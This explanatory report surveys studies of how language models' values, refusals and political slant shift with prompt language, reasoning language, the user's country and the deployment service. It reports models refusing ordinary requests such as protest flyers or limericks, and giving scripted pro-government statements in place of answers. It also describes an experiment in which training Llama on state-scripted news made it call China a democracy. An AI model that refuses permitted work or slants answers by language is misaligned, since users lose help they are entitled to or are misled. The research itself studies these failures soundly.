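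A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, found a similar split between topics in newer models. Two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) scored topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society". In Arabic, the scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed less between languages.

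Each score averaged only 20 samples in one of four languages. Repeating a prompt averages out random variation but can't correct a translation that shifts the meaning. The larger models seemed to vary more between languages than the smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi and in no other language, although it gave most topics nearly the same score elsewhere. This makes it very likely that the model would refuse that Hindi prompt at least 86% of the time. The result is very little evidence about other Hindi prompts, because all 20 attempts were at the same task and a single mistranslated word could have caused every refusal.

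### Political writing and personal advice

People more often ask an assistant to explain or write something than to give a yes or a score out of 100. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) asked for an analysis of a document by Ukrainian civil society groups, using equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian. The Russian analysis described the groups as illegitimate elites who were undermining a democratic mandate, much as Russian state media do. The Ukrainian analysis described them as legitimate participants in democratic debate. A reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed. The study covers a single document, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

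*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often models express different values in different languages. The researchers had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. Software then measured where the neutral passages fell between the same model's passages for and against. For example, a model's neutral Thai passage on immigration might be closer to its Thai passages in favour, while its neutral English passage was midway between the two sides.

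Most of the variation (88%) was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. The other 12% came from differences in model, topic or language. Language accounted for 62% of this remainder, about five times the share for choice of model (12%), but only about 7% of all the variation (0.62 × 12%).

The 88% includes more than the effect of wording, because the ten prompts also asked for different kinds of text, such as a news article or an editorial, and for different aspects of the topic. In a cleaner test, Amayuelas and colleagues swapped one short phrase for a near-synonym, such as "about" for "regarding". This moved the neutral point by 0.16 units on average, compared with 0.09 for a change of model and 0.28 for a change of language, which is less than twice the effect of changing a phrase.

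The effect of language depended mostly on the topic. Particular combinations of language and topic explained 6% of the variation, while a tendency for one language to favour the same side on every topic explained only 1%. The pattern matched cultural values in the countries concerned no better than chance. It was similar across the 11 models, which suggests that one company's training did not cause it. But every model received the same translated phrases, so the translations could have caused some of the similarity.

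Results are less uniform for advice on personal problems. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave three models ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and mental health. To isolate the effect of language, it compared English prompts with prompts in the user's own language that named the same country. Other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). In the user's language, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 0.14 points towards the group and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved 0.14 points towards the individual, while GPT-5.4 did not change significantly. Both shifts are small, and neither would clearly be significant after correcting for testing three models.

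### Do the answers really reveal values?

When people's survey answers show a preference for family duty, we assume they will show it elsewhere too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether that assumption holds for five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave the models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format. One test reversed the order of the options, and another asked for an option's text instead of its number.

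These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the human populations of 15 countries. A comparison of languages that doesn't control for format could therefore mistake its effects for cultural differences. Suppose the English questionnaire lists "strongly agree" first, the Arabic one lists "strongly disagree" first, and a model tends to pick the first option. The model would seem to hold different values in the two languages, even though only the order of the options caused the difference.

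Forced choices can create a similar illusion. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option and also found a ranking. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

That result rules out reading the forced ranking as the model's settled view, but the ranking may still be meaningful. A model may have learned that "no preference" is the proper reply to such a question and still favour one nationality in a task where it has to choose, such as shortlisting job applicants. Khan and colleagues do not call such tests fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and look for changes that would overturn the result.

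In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) made several such changes to the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale and a social scale. They tested five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each. Every shift between languages that did not depend on a few statements was more than twice as large as the variation between runs, so randomness alone is unlikely to explain these shifts. They then replaced the official translations with machine translations, and in another test reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back.

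The table shows how far GPT-5.2's economic score moved. Negative numbers mean a move to the left.

| Questionnaire | From English to French | From English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Official versions | −1.72 | −0.09 |
| Machine translations | −1.63 | +0.25 |
| Reworded versions | −3.06 | −1.03 |

GPT-5.2 was further left in French than in English with every wording, but the gap nearly doubled when the wording changed. In Spanish, whether it was to the left or right of its English position depended on the wording. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tried a different political test and again found differences between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction. They conclude that a score describes a model in one language on one questionnaire, not its political position in general.

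Barmettler's Swiss data support this even within German. The models' answers were closest to left-wing parties' positions on a questionnaire about policy proposals, but most of the same models were closest to centrist parties on the referendums. Grok answered no on 91% of the proposals where a yes was progressive and on 94% of those where a yes was conservative. If the test had included only progressive proposals, Grok's tendency to answer no would have looked like conservatism.

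Personality tests have the same weakness. In a *Royal Society Open Science* study, five models took a 60-item personality test 30 times in English and Chinese, according to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (October 2026). GPT-4o scored higher for openness in English (4.74 out of 5, against 4.03 in Chinese), while DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in Chinese (4.81 against 4.38). Both models are now old, but their opposite results are hard to explain by a Chinese cultural effect common to all models.

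Some results hold when the format changes. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. They asked it to answer a 24-item values survey as various Saudi and American people, in English and Arabic, and phrased the request in eight ways. The difference between the Saudi and American answers had the same direction in all eight, and was smaller in Arabic. This is one unusual model, but it shows that instability is a reason to test survey results rather than dismiss them all.

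The strongest evidence against large differences comes from Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* Before comparing languages, they excluded unstable models, keeping the six of 15 that passed, on average, at least half of the tests of robustness to wording. They asked these six about 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and found very few significant differences between languages. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

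Weeber and colleagues tested older, mostly small models in five closely related languages, so larger differences could still exist between English and Arabic. They also averaged the answers over all the statements on an issue, such as the 38 about the welfare state, so opposite differences on individual statements could have cancelled out.

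## Where do differences between languages come from?

Models answer differently in different languages partly because the amount and content of their training text differ by language. The best evidence is on political topics. Models tend to be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, and researchers have identified state-controlled news in the training text as a likely cause. Safety training and the language in which a model writes its intermediate reasoning probably matter too, but there is less evidence for them.

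Each possible cause predicts a different pattern.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Less text in some languages | More errors and omissions in those languages on most topics, without a lean to one side |
| Different content in the text | A lean to one side on topics where the texts disagree, even in languages with plenty of text |
| Safety training mostly in some languages | Different rates of refusal and harmful compliance, even where the model has the same facts |
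| Knowledge only partly shared between languages | Right answers in one language and wrong ones in another, for the same fact |
| Reasoning language | A different answer when only the reasoning language changes |

The 29-point drop in accuracy on medical questions in Zulu is consistent with a shortage of Zulu training text. A shortage of text does not explain why a model described the same Ukrainian civil society groups as illegitimate in Russian and legitimate in Ukrainian. That looks more like the result of differences in the content of the Russian and Ukrainian training text.

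Some of these causes have an effect only in combination. Different content in each language can produce different answers only if part of what the model learns stays tied to the language it came in. If the model pooled everything it learned, Chinese and English newspapers would together shape one answer, which it would give in both languages.

### From state media to chatbots

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues give the fullest account of how content in one language affects a model's answers. They argue that governments that control their country's media also influence language models, perhaps unintentionally, because the models learn from internet text. They ran six studies, the first five about China.

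| Study | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched open training data for state-coordinated text | Description |
| 2 | Tested whether commercial models had memorised such text | Indirect sign of what companies trained on |
| 3 | Trained an open model on such text | Experiment on training data |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Experiment on prompt language |
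| 5 | Did the same with real people's questions | Experiment on prompt language |
| 6 | Compared 37 countries | Correlation |

Outsiders can't change the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, so no experiment tests every step from state media to a commercial model's answer. Waight and colleagues say that the results of each of the six studies have other possible explanations, but that state influence best fits all six.

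**Study 1** compared two collections of Chinese news with nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from a public archive of web pages. One collection held about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The researchers counted two documents as a match if the two shared so many five-word sequences that human readers usually concluded text had been copied.

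About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched state text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while for football and the weather it was close to the overall rate. The matches outnumber the pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1, but this comparison counts copies of state text and not copies of Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for both in the same way, state text was still 12 times as common. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still train on most of this text.

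Study 2 looked for signs that commercial models had learned from the same material. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words at temperature 0, and checked whether its continuation closely matched the other ten. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore very probably seen the state's wording in training, but this doesn't show that the wording affects their answers to other questions.

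Study 3 tested that effect directly. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained separate copies on different Chinese documents: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary web pages. They saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and then trained each version in English to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model trained without the additional Chinese documents.

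After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. This figure doesn't show how much more favourable the answers were, but some changes were large. The original model called China an autocracy, and it still did after training on 64,000 ordinary web pages. After training on 64,000 scripted articles instead, it called China a democracy.

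All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. Since the other news covered similar topics, the extra effect probably came from the government's wording and not just from exposure to Chinese news. Answers in other languages also shifted, most strongly in Traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which is also their order by token overlap with Simplified Chinese. English answers shifted too.

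The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. The Chinese articles were added near the end of Llama's training, and later text tends to have more influence. In a commercial model's training, such articles are mixed with a vast amount of other text. Waight and colleagues therefore claim only to have shown a plausible mechanism, though they got the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

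Study 4 tested whether commercial models favour China more in Chinese than in English, as this mechanism predicts. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt, both translated into the same language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing. The gap therefore can't be a general warmth in one language, like the one Anthropic observed in Claude's Hindi conversations.

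When models judged the answers, they rated the Chinese one more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. If a shortage of Chinese text caused the difference, it should shrink in stronger models, which usually have smaller gaps in accuracy between languages. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

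Study 5 replaced the researchers' questions with ones that people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. The models again favoured China more in Chinese. Half of the political requests in a sample of the ChatGPT conversations were for school essays or work documents, so the slant could also reach people who never used a chatbot.

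Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so a country's own media probably supply much of the political text in that language. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable than the answer in English.

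### Is state control really the cause?

Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, some of their languages have little text online. A model that writes poor Turkmen might give blander answers about every government, and its answers about Turkmenistan's would then look like praise. Waight and colleagues tested for this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern disappeared. Weak language skills are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but other factors that accompany a controlled press still could.

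Patriotism is harder to rule out as an explanation. People often write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, so Chinese text might favour China even if the government controlled nothing. In study 3, ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable. But the state affects those pages too, by removing criticism, so they don't show how uncontrolled Chinese writing would influence a model.

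A comparison within Chinese gives some evidence about the cause. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked seven models about more than 1,100 subjects that censors in China restrict, using the same words and grammar in both scripts, so differences in translation can't explain the results. In one example, ChatGPT's Simplified answer about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while its Traditional answer described mass detention and genocide.

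The overall results were less clear than this example. In four of the seven models, answers in Traditional Chinese expressed significantly stronger opinions. Ahmed and colleagues also trained a program to recognise censored text. It flagged the Simplified answers more in four models, but the Traditional answers more in the two Claude models. Some models' answers also differed between scripts on a control set of ordinary subjects. The script clearly affects the content of the answers, but censorship explains only part of the effect.

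The *Nature* team wrote in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect governments to try. Other institutions can also influence models without propaganda. In a small additional study of childhood vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health information shapes a model's answers in a country's language. A parent may be better off with an answer that follows the local schedule.

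### Newer models, and agreement without neutrality

The models in the *Nature* paper were old by the time it came out, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The cross-country pattern also held for GPT-5.5.

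DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, had the smallest gap, with its Chinese answer the more favourable one in only 59% of comparisons. Its English answers already described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy" and its legal system as fundamentally fair, so the small gap is not a sign of balance.

*Cross-Model Audit* avoids this mistake by putting every model's answers in both languages on a single scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each combination of model and language a strength s. The chance that combination A's answer is more favourable to China than combination B's is s_A/(s_A + s_B). Suppose one model has a strength of 44 in Chinese and 30 in English. Its Chinese answer will be more favourable than its English one 59% of the time (44/74 ≈ 0.59). For a second model, with strengths of 2 and 0.5, the figure is 80%, although even its Chinese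 answers are far less favourable to China than the first model's English ones. A comparison between one model's two languages depends only on the ratio of their strengths, so it can't detect a slant that both languages share.

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of the nine models in both languages. The odds that its answer would be judged more favourable than an average model's were about 40 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

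Refusals make the newer results less certain. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more than a fifth of the questions in at least one language, and the researchers left those questions out. If a model criticises a leader in English but refuses in Chinese, that difference is missing from the results. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models reproduce more phrases from state media, but the researchers gave those models more room to answer and told them to continue the text without comment, so the increase may come partly from the method.

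Models can avoid a gap between languages on at least some topics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, but GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 scored perfectly in both. That test had only ten prompts. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 still had a gap on the 828 broader questions in *Model Audit*, so a developer that has achieved consistency on one famous dispute may not have achieved it on other topics.

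### Refusals depend on more than the training text

Refusals depend heavily on what developers train a model to decline, so they may not follow the same pattern as opinions. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models from China and elsewhere on 145 political questions. All of them refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese-made and other models was larger than this language gap. The gap between the two groups of models shrank on less sensitive questions. The developer's choices, or the rules it has to follow, therefore seem to affect refusals more than the prompt's language does.

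Ahmed and colleagues' data also suggest that refusals and opinions have partly different causes. The language of the prompt had a large effect on whether a model answered, while the script of the reply affected the opinions it expressed. They asked seven models for the same information in Chinese and in English, telling the models to reply in Chinese to the English prompts. Together, the models refused 17,685 times after Chinese prompts and 8,741 times after English ones, and every model except GPT-4o refused more after Chinese prompts. The difference in opinions between the two scripts did not shrink when the prompts were in English. It was significant in six models, compared with four when the prompts were in Chinese.

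Incomplete transfer of safety training from English would not explain why models refuse more in Chinese, because it would make them refuse less. Developers may have trained models to be more careful with Chinese prompts, or the models may misread harmless Chinese prompts as risky. Some of the refusals counted for Gemini may not come from the model, because the count includes errors returned by Google's service. Researchers can't separate these explanations without knowing how much safety training each company did in each language. Experiments that transfer refusal training from one language to others could provide more direct evidence.

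### Shared concepts, different answers

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude uses some of the same features in English, French and Chinese. Features are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to something recognisable, such as a grammatical ending or the idea of a season. Research on the inside of models supports neither the idea that a model has a separate system for each language nor the idea that it translates everything into English and back.

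In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) examined where in a model this sharing happens. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. The score is the entropy of that spread divided by its maximum, and ranges from 0 (active in one language) to 1 (equally active in all five). A feature split evenly between two languages would score log 2/log 5, or about 0.43.

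A model processes text in a series of layers. The scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. So the model starts with the words of a particular language, works partly with shared concepts, and then returns to a particular language to write. The pattern appeared even when English made up 90% of the training text, and also in a model trained without any English. Harrasse and colleagues could also make a model answer in a different language by changing a small set of features in the last layers.

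Errors can enter at each stage. Software often splits Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers have to reassemble before the model can do anything else. Features in the middle and late layers can also be too weak in some languages to produce the right word, so the model may have the concept but still fail to give the answer. The models studied had at most 178 million parameters, though a Llama model with about a billion showed the same pattern of layers.

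A model that uses the same concepts across languages can still make different errors and express different opinions depending on the language. Suppose a model uses the same concept of China in English and Chinese, and is choosing between "autocratic" and "democratic" to describe the country. The shared features give "autocratic" a score 1 point higher, so in English the model will choose it 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If features active only in Chinese add 2 points to "democratic", then "democratic" leads by 1 point in Chinese, and the model will choose "autocratic" only 27% of the time.

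Sharing more knowledge between languages should make a model's answers agree more often, but it won't necessarily make them more accurate or balanced. It can also spread a slant from one language to others, as when the scripted Chinese articles changed Llama's answers in Japanese and English.

### The language of reasoning

Most tests change the language of the whole exchange, so if a model judges a dilemma differently in Chinese, the cause could be how it read the story or the language it reasoned in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two by testing all four combinations of input and reasoning language. Nine reasoning models judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly in 847 personal disputes from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection.

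Here is how the method works, with invented figures for the share of narrators whom a model judges to be in the wrong.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45% | 37% |
| Story in Chinese | 42% | 36% |

An ordinary test would compare only the 45% with the 36%. With all four figures, we can see that changing the reasoning language moves the result by 8 points for English stories and 6 for Chinese ones, an average of 7. Changing the story's language moves it by 3 points or 1 point, depending on the reasoning language, an average of 2.

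In the real data, changing the reasoning language moved the share of harsh verdicts on the Reddit disputes by an average of 7.16 points, while changing the story's language moved it by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34. Models were generally more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. The effect ranged from more than 20 points for Baidu's Ernie to less than 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

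For most models, however, changing the reasoning language flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the story's language. On the Chinese dilemmas, four models flipped more verdicts when the story's language changed. Reasoning in Chinese probably pushed most verdicts towards leniency, while translating the story pushed them in both directions, so its effects partly cancelled out. A company checking whether its model is stricter in one language should therefore look first at the reasoning language, although the story's language matters about as much to an individual user.

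Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' priorities changed, by measuring how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and equality predicted a harsh verdict. The considerations ranked similarly in all four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. They call this "calibration drift, not value drift", meaning that the models weighed the same considerations but set a different threshold for blame.

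The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. The models may have been more lenient in Chinese because they deliberated less, not because of anything particular to the language. Some models also ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among those that mostly complied, reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of story language on the Chinese dilemmas, instead of twice the effect. Each condition ran only once, so random variation between runs can't be estimated. The written reasoning may also differ from the calculations that produce the verdict.

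The experiment used only two languages, so it can't show whether Chinese in particular makes models lenient or whether any language other than English would. It also covered only personal disputes. Nobody has yet shown whether a model that receives a question in Chinese about China's government would answer less favourably if it reasoned in English.

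## What changes with the user's country or the place of deployment?

Models give different answers when a country appears in the prompt or in a product's hidden instructions, and national law can change which questions a service answers. It is much less clear whether a user's physical location matters in itself, because few studies have tested this and the largest changed several other things at the same time.

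### Five meanings of "region"

A deployment region is the country or market where a company offers a system, including its local rules, product settings and servers. "Region" can therefore refer to any of these, and each could change an answer differently.

| What "region" can mean | How it could change an answer |
|---|---|
| Where the server stands | Servers in different places may have different chips or software, which changes rounding and occasionally the answer |
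| Where the user appears to be | The service reads the user's network address or account details, and may block the request, filter the answer or tell the model the country |
| A country named in the prompt or system settings | The model reads the name as part of the text and adapts its answer |
| The law the product must obey | The company blocks topics, adds warnings or withdraws the product |
| The developer's country | Its laws and its choice of training text and trainers shape the model, wherever people later use it |

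These countries can differ. A German tourist in Singapore might use a Chinese model that an American company runs on servers in Japan.

A model's only information about where its server and user are comes from the text it receives. If the tourist asks how to grow cannabis at home, her location can affect the answer only through the software around the model. That software might block her request, send it to a different server, filter the answer, or add to the prompt that she is in Singapore.

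### A country in the question

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested what happens when only the country named in the question changes. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, sent ten models the same requests about ten places, repeating each request five times. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). All requests were in English and came from an Australian network address, and most of the servers were in the United States.

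When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. They refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion for both groups of places. They refused almost all requests for content about violence, wherever it was set.

The user was always in Australia, where it is legal to mock the king of Thailand, but some refusals cited Thai law. The reasons a model gives for refusing are poor evidence of the real cause. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying that it could not criticise any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against Charles III.

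Restrictive laws can't fully explain the refusals, because models refused more requests about Taiwan than about at least one of the restrictive places. The refusals may reflect how politically sensitive a topic is in the models' training text, or the danger that protesters face. That danger is a reasonable concern if someone plans to hand out flyers in Bangkok, but it is a weaker reason to refuse to write a limerick.

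### A country in the settings

Companies often add the user's country to a model's system prompt so it can answer questions about local matters. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, measured what this does when the location is irrelevant. They paired each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, with each of 193 countries, for a total of 19,300 answers per model. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant for a user in the chosen country. They counted the answers that explicitly referred to that country.

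Without a location, at most 0.04% of answers did so. With one in the system prompt, the rate was 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.7% for Qwen3-8B, 12.2% for GPT-5-nano, 12.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 21.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the country appeared instead in a short user profile before the user's request, Claude's rate rose to 16.0%, so where a company puts the location can matter as much as which model it chooses.

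Col and Chan also tested whether the format had an effect without any real country, by setting the location to "Unknown".

| Llama 3.1 8B's system prompt | Answers with an unwanted mention |
|---|---|
| No location | 0.04% |
| Location given as "Unknown" | 2.23% |
| Location given as a real country | 21.63% |

They treat the final rate as a product of three numbers: the rate without a location, the effect of the format, and the effect of the country's name. For Llama, this gives 0.04% × 56 × 9.7 ≈ 22%. The format multiplies the rate by a larger factor, but the name adds more percentage points (19.4, compared with 2.2 for the format).

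The difference in percentage points is a better guide to what users would notice than the factor of 56. The factor is also unreliable, because the 0.04% is based on only eight answers, and four more would have reduced the factor to about 36. Some of the format's effect may be specific to the word "Unknown", which models sometimes treated as a place name, as in "the best vacation spots for Unknown locals".

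The system prompt also included an instruction to avoid being generic, which may have encouraged the models to add local details. The user profile had no such instruction but still led to many unwanted mentions, so the instruction can't be the only cause.

Most of these mentions are harmless. An Australian who asks for an action film plot may be pleased to get a car chase through Sydney. But the method counts only explicit references, so it would miss changes in slang, assumptions or stereotypes. It also doesn't test whether answers became less accurate or refusals more frequent.

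### Which country's law does a model assume?

If neither the user nor the software names a country, the model has to ask for one, assume one or give a general answer. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They gave the models 60 short phrases, in English or Chinese, that named no country and covered subjects such as tax, pensions and protection against discrimination.

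They ran each prompt with three system prompts and labelled all 2,520 answers by hand, according to which country's laws and institutions each answer relied on. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the original labels on 83% of them. The table combines the results for all seven models.

| System prompt | English answers that assumed the United States | Chinese answers that assumed China |
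|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

When the model wasn't pushed to give a single answer, most English answers compared several countries or stayed general. The 74.5% figure therefore applies only to products whose instructions push the model to commit to one answer. In Chinese, about half the answers assumed China regardless of the system prompt.

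The prompt's language had more effect than the developer's country on which country's law a model assumed. American models almost never assumed American law when the prompt was in Chinese. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese models assumed the United States in 81.1% of cases, more often than the American models did (69.6%).

A model can sensibly guess that many people who write in Chinese are asking about China, but that guess misleads a Chinese student in Germany who wants to know about unemployment insurance. A Canadian who asks in English about income tax could get American tax brackets. Such an answer may accurately describe another country's rules, so nothing in it looks false, and recent immigrants are among the people least likely to notice the mistake. The assumption does much less harm if the answer begins by saying which country it describes.

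Wang and Suresh can't say how often this happens in practice, because real users usually write whole questions and often give some context. They ran each combination only once, at a low temperature, and could not rule out that translation or hidden instructions from the companies affected the results. But the effect went in the same direction in all seven models with all three system prompts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

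Including a location in the system prompt should help with this problem, even though it also causes unwanted mentions of that location. The same line that leads a model to add Sydney to an Australian user's film plot would also indicate which country's tax law applies.

### Asking from different places

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether a user's apparent location changes a model's answers. They used VPNs, which make a request appear to come from another country, to question eight online models as if from 12 countries. They also ran other models on their own servers. In total, they collected more than 700,000 answers to sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages.

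Location most clearly affected access. OpenAI's models were unavailable in China, Cuba, Iran and Russia at the time, while DeepSeek's could be used from all 12 countries. A user in Tehran therefore had far fewer models to choose from than one in Berlin.

The evidence on the answers themselves is harder to interpret. Lipphardt and colleagues counted an answer as moderated if the model refused, evaded the question, buried the answer in warnings or otherwise held back. Requests from Russia had the highest rate of moderated answers, at 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%.

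But only three of the eight online models were available in Russia. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate in the study (38.4%), but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.6%). This different mix of models could raise Russia's average even if each model behaved the same in every country.

Results for a single model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its answers to German political statements when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. The gap is large, but this result was among the most variable from many combinations of model, topic and country. Lipphardt and colleagues did not repeat their queries, so they could not measure how much the answers vary by chance. They also chose half of the statements at random, and the selection may have differed between countries.

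They also stated the user's location in prompts to Qwen 2.5, which they ran on their own server. This made no significant difference to the model's moderation rate. A location in the prompt may therefore change the details of an answer more easily than whether the model refuses, but the check covered only one older model.

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, compared safety results from five cities and detected no effect of location. However, the study had only three runs per city, relied on VPNs and had too little statistical power to rule out a modest effect.

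### One model, hosted and downloaded

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-documented case of national law changing a service. It offers its models through its own app and website, and lets anyone download the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* names two sets of Chinese rules, the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 provisions on online content, that require companies to filter content and penalise those that don't.

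A copy of the model on someone else's computer runs without DeepSeek's filters. If the copy still withholds something, the restriction must be in the weights. If only DeepSeek's own service withholds it, the cause is probably a filter or setting outside the model, provided both run the same version.

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's official app has filters outside the model that check both prompts and answers, and interrupt or overwrite answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), which compared DeepSeek with ChatGPT, DeepSeek consistently answered 12 questions, including "Is China a democracy?", with a standard reply suggesting a change of topic. The block seemed to come from the website, not the model.

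Other restrictions are trained into the model's weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model did not answer normally, after removing any that three American models treated as unsafe. This filtering was necessary because an earlier collection of prompts on sensitive Chinese topics contained many harmful requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini also declined about 83% of the prompts in that collection. R1's restrictions remained when people ran the model privately.

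R1 openly refused in only 2.7% of its responses to these prompts. The other 97.3% were standard statements praising China or its government's position, which R1 gave without its usual intermediate reasoning. A test that counted only refusals would have missed these statements. Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts that set off this behaviour, so their figures don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

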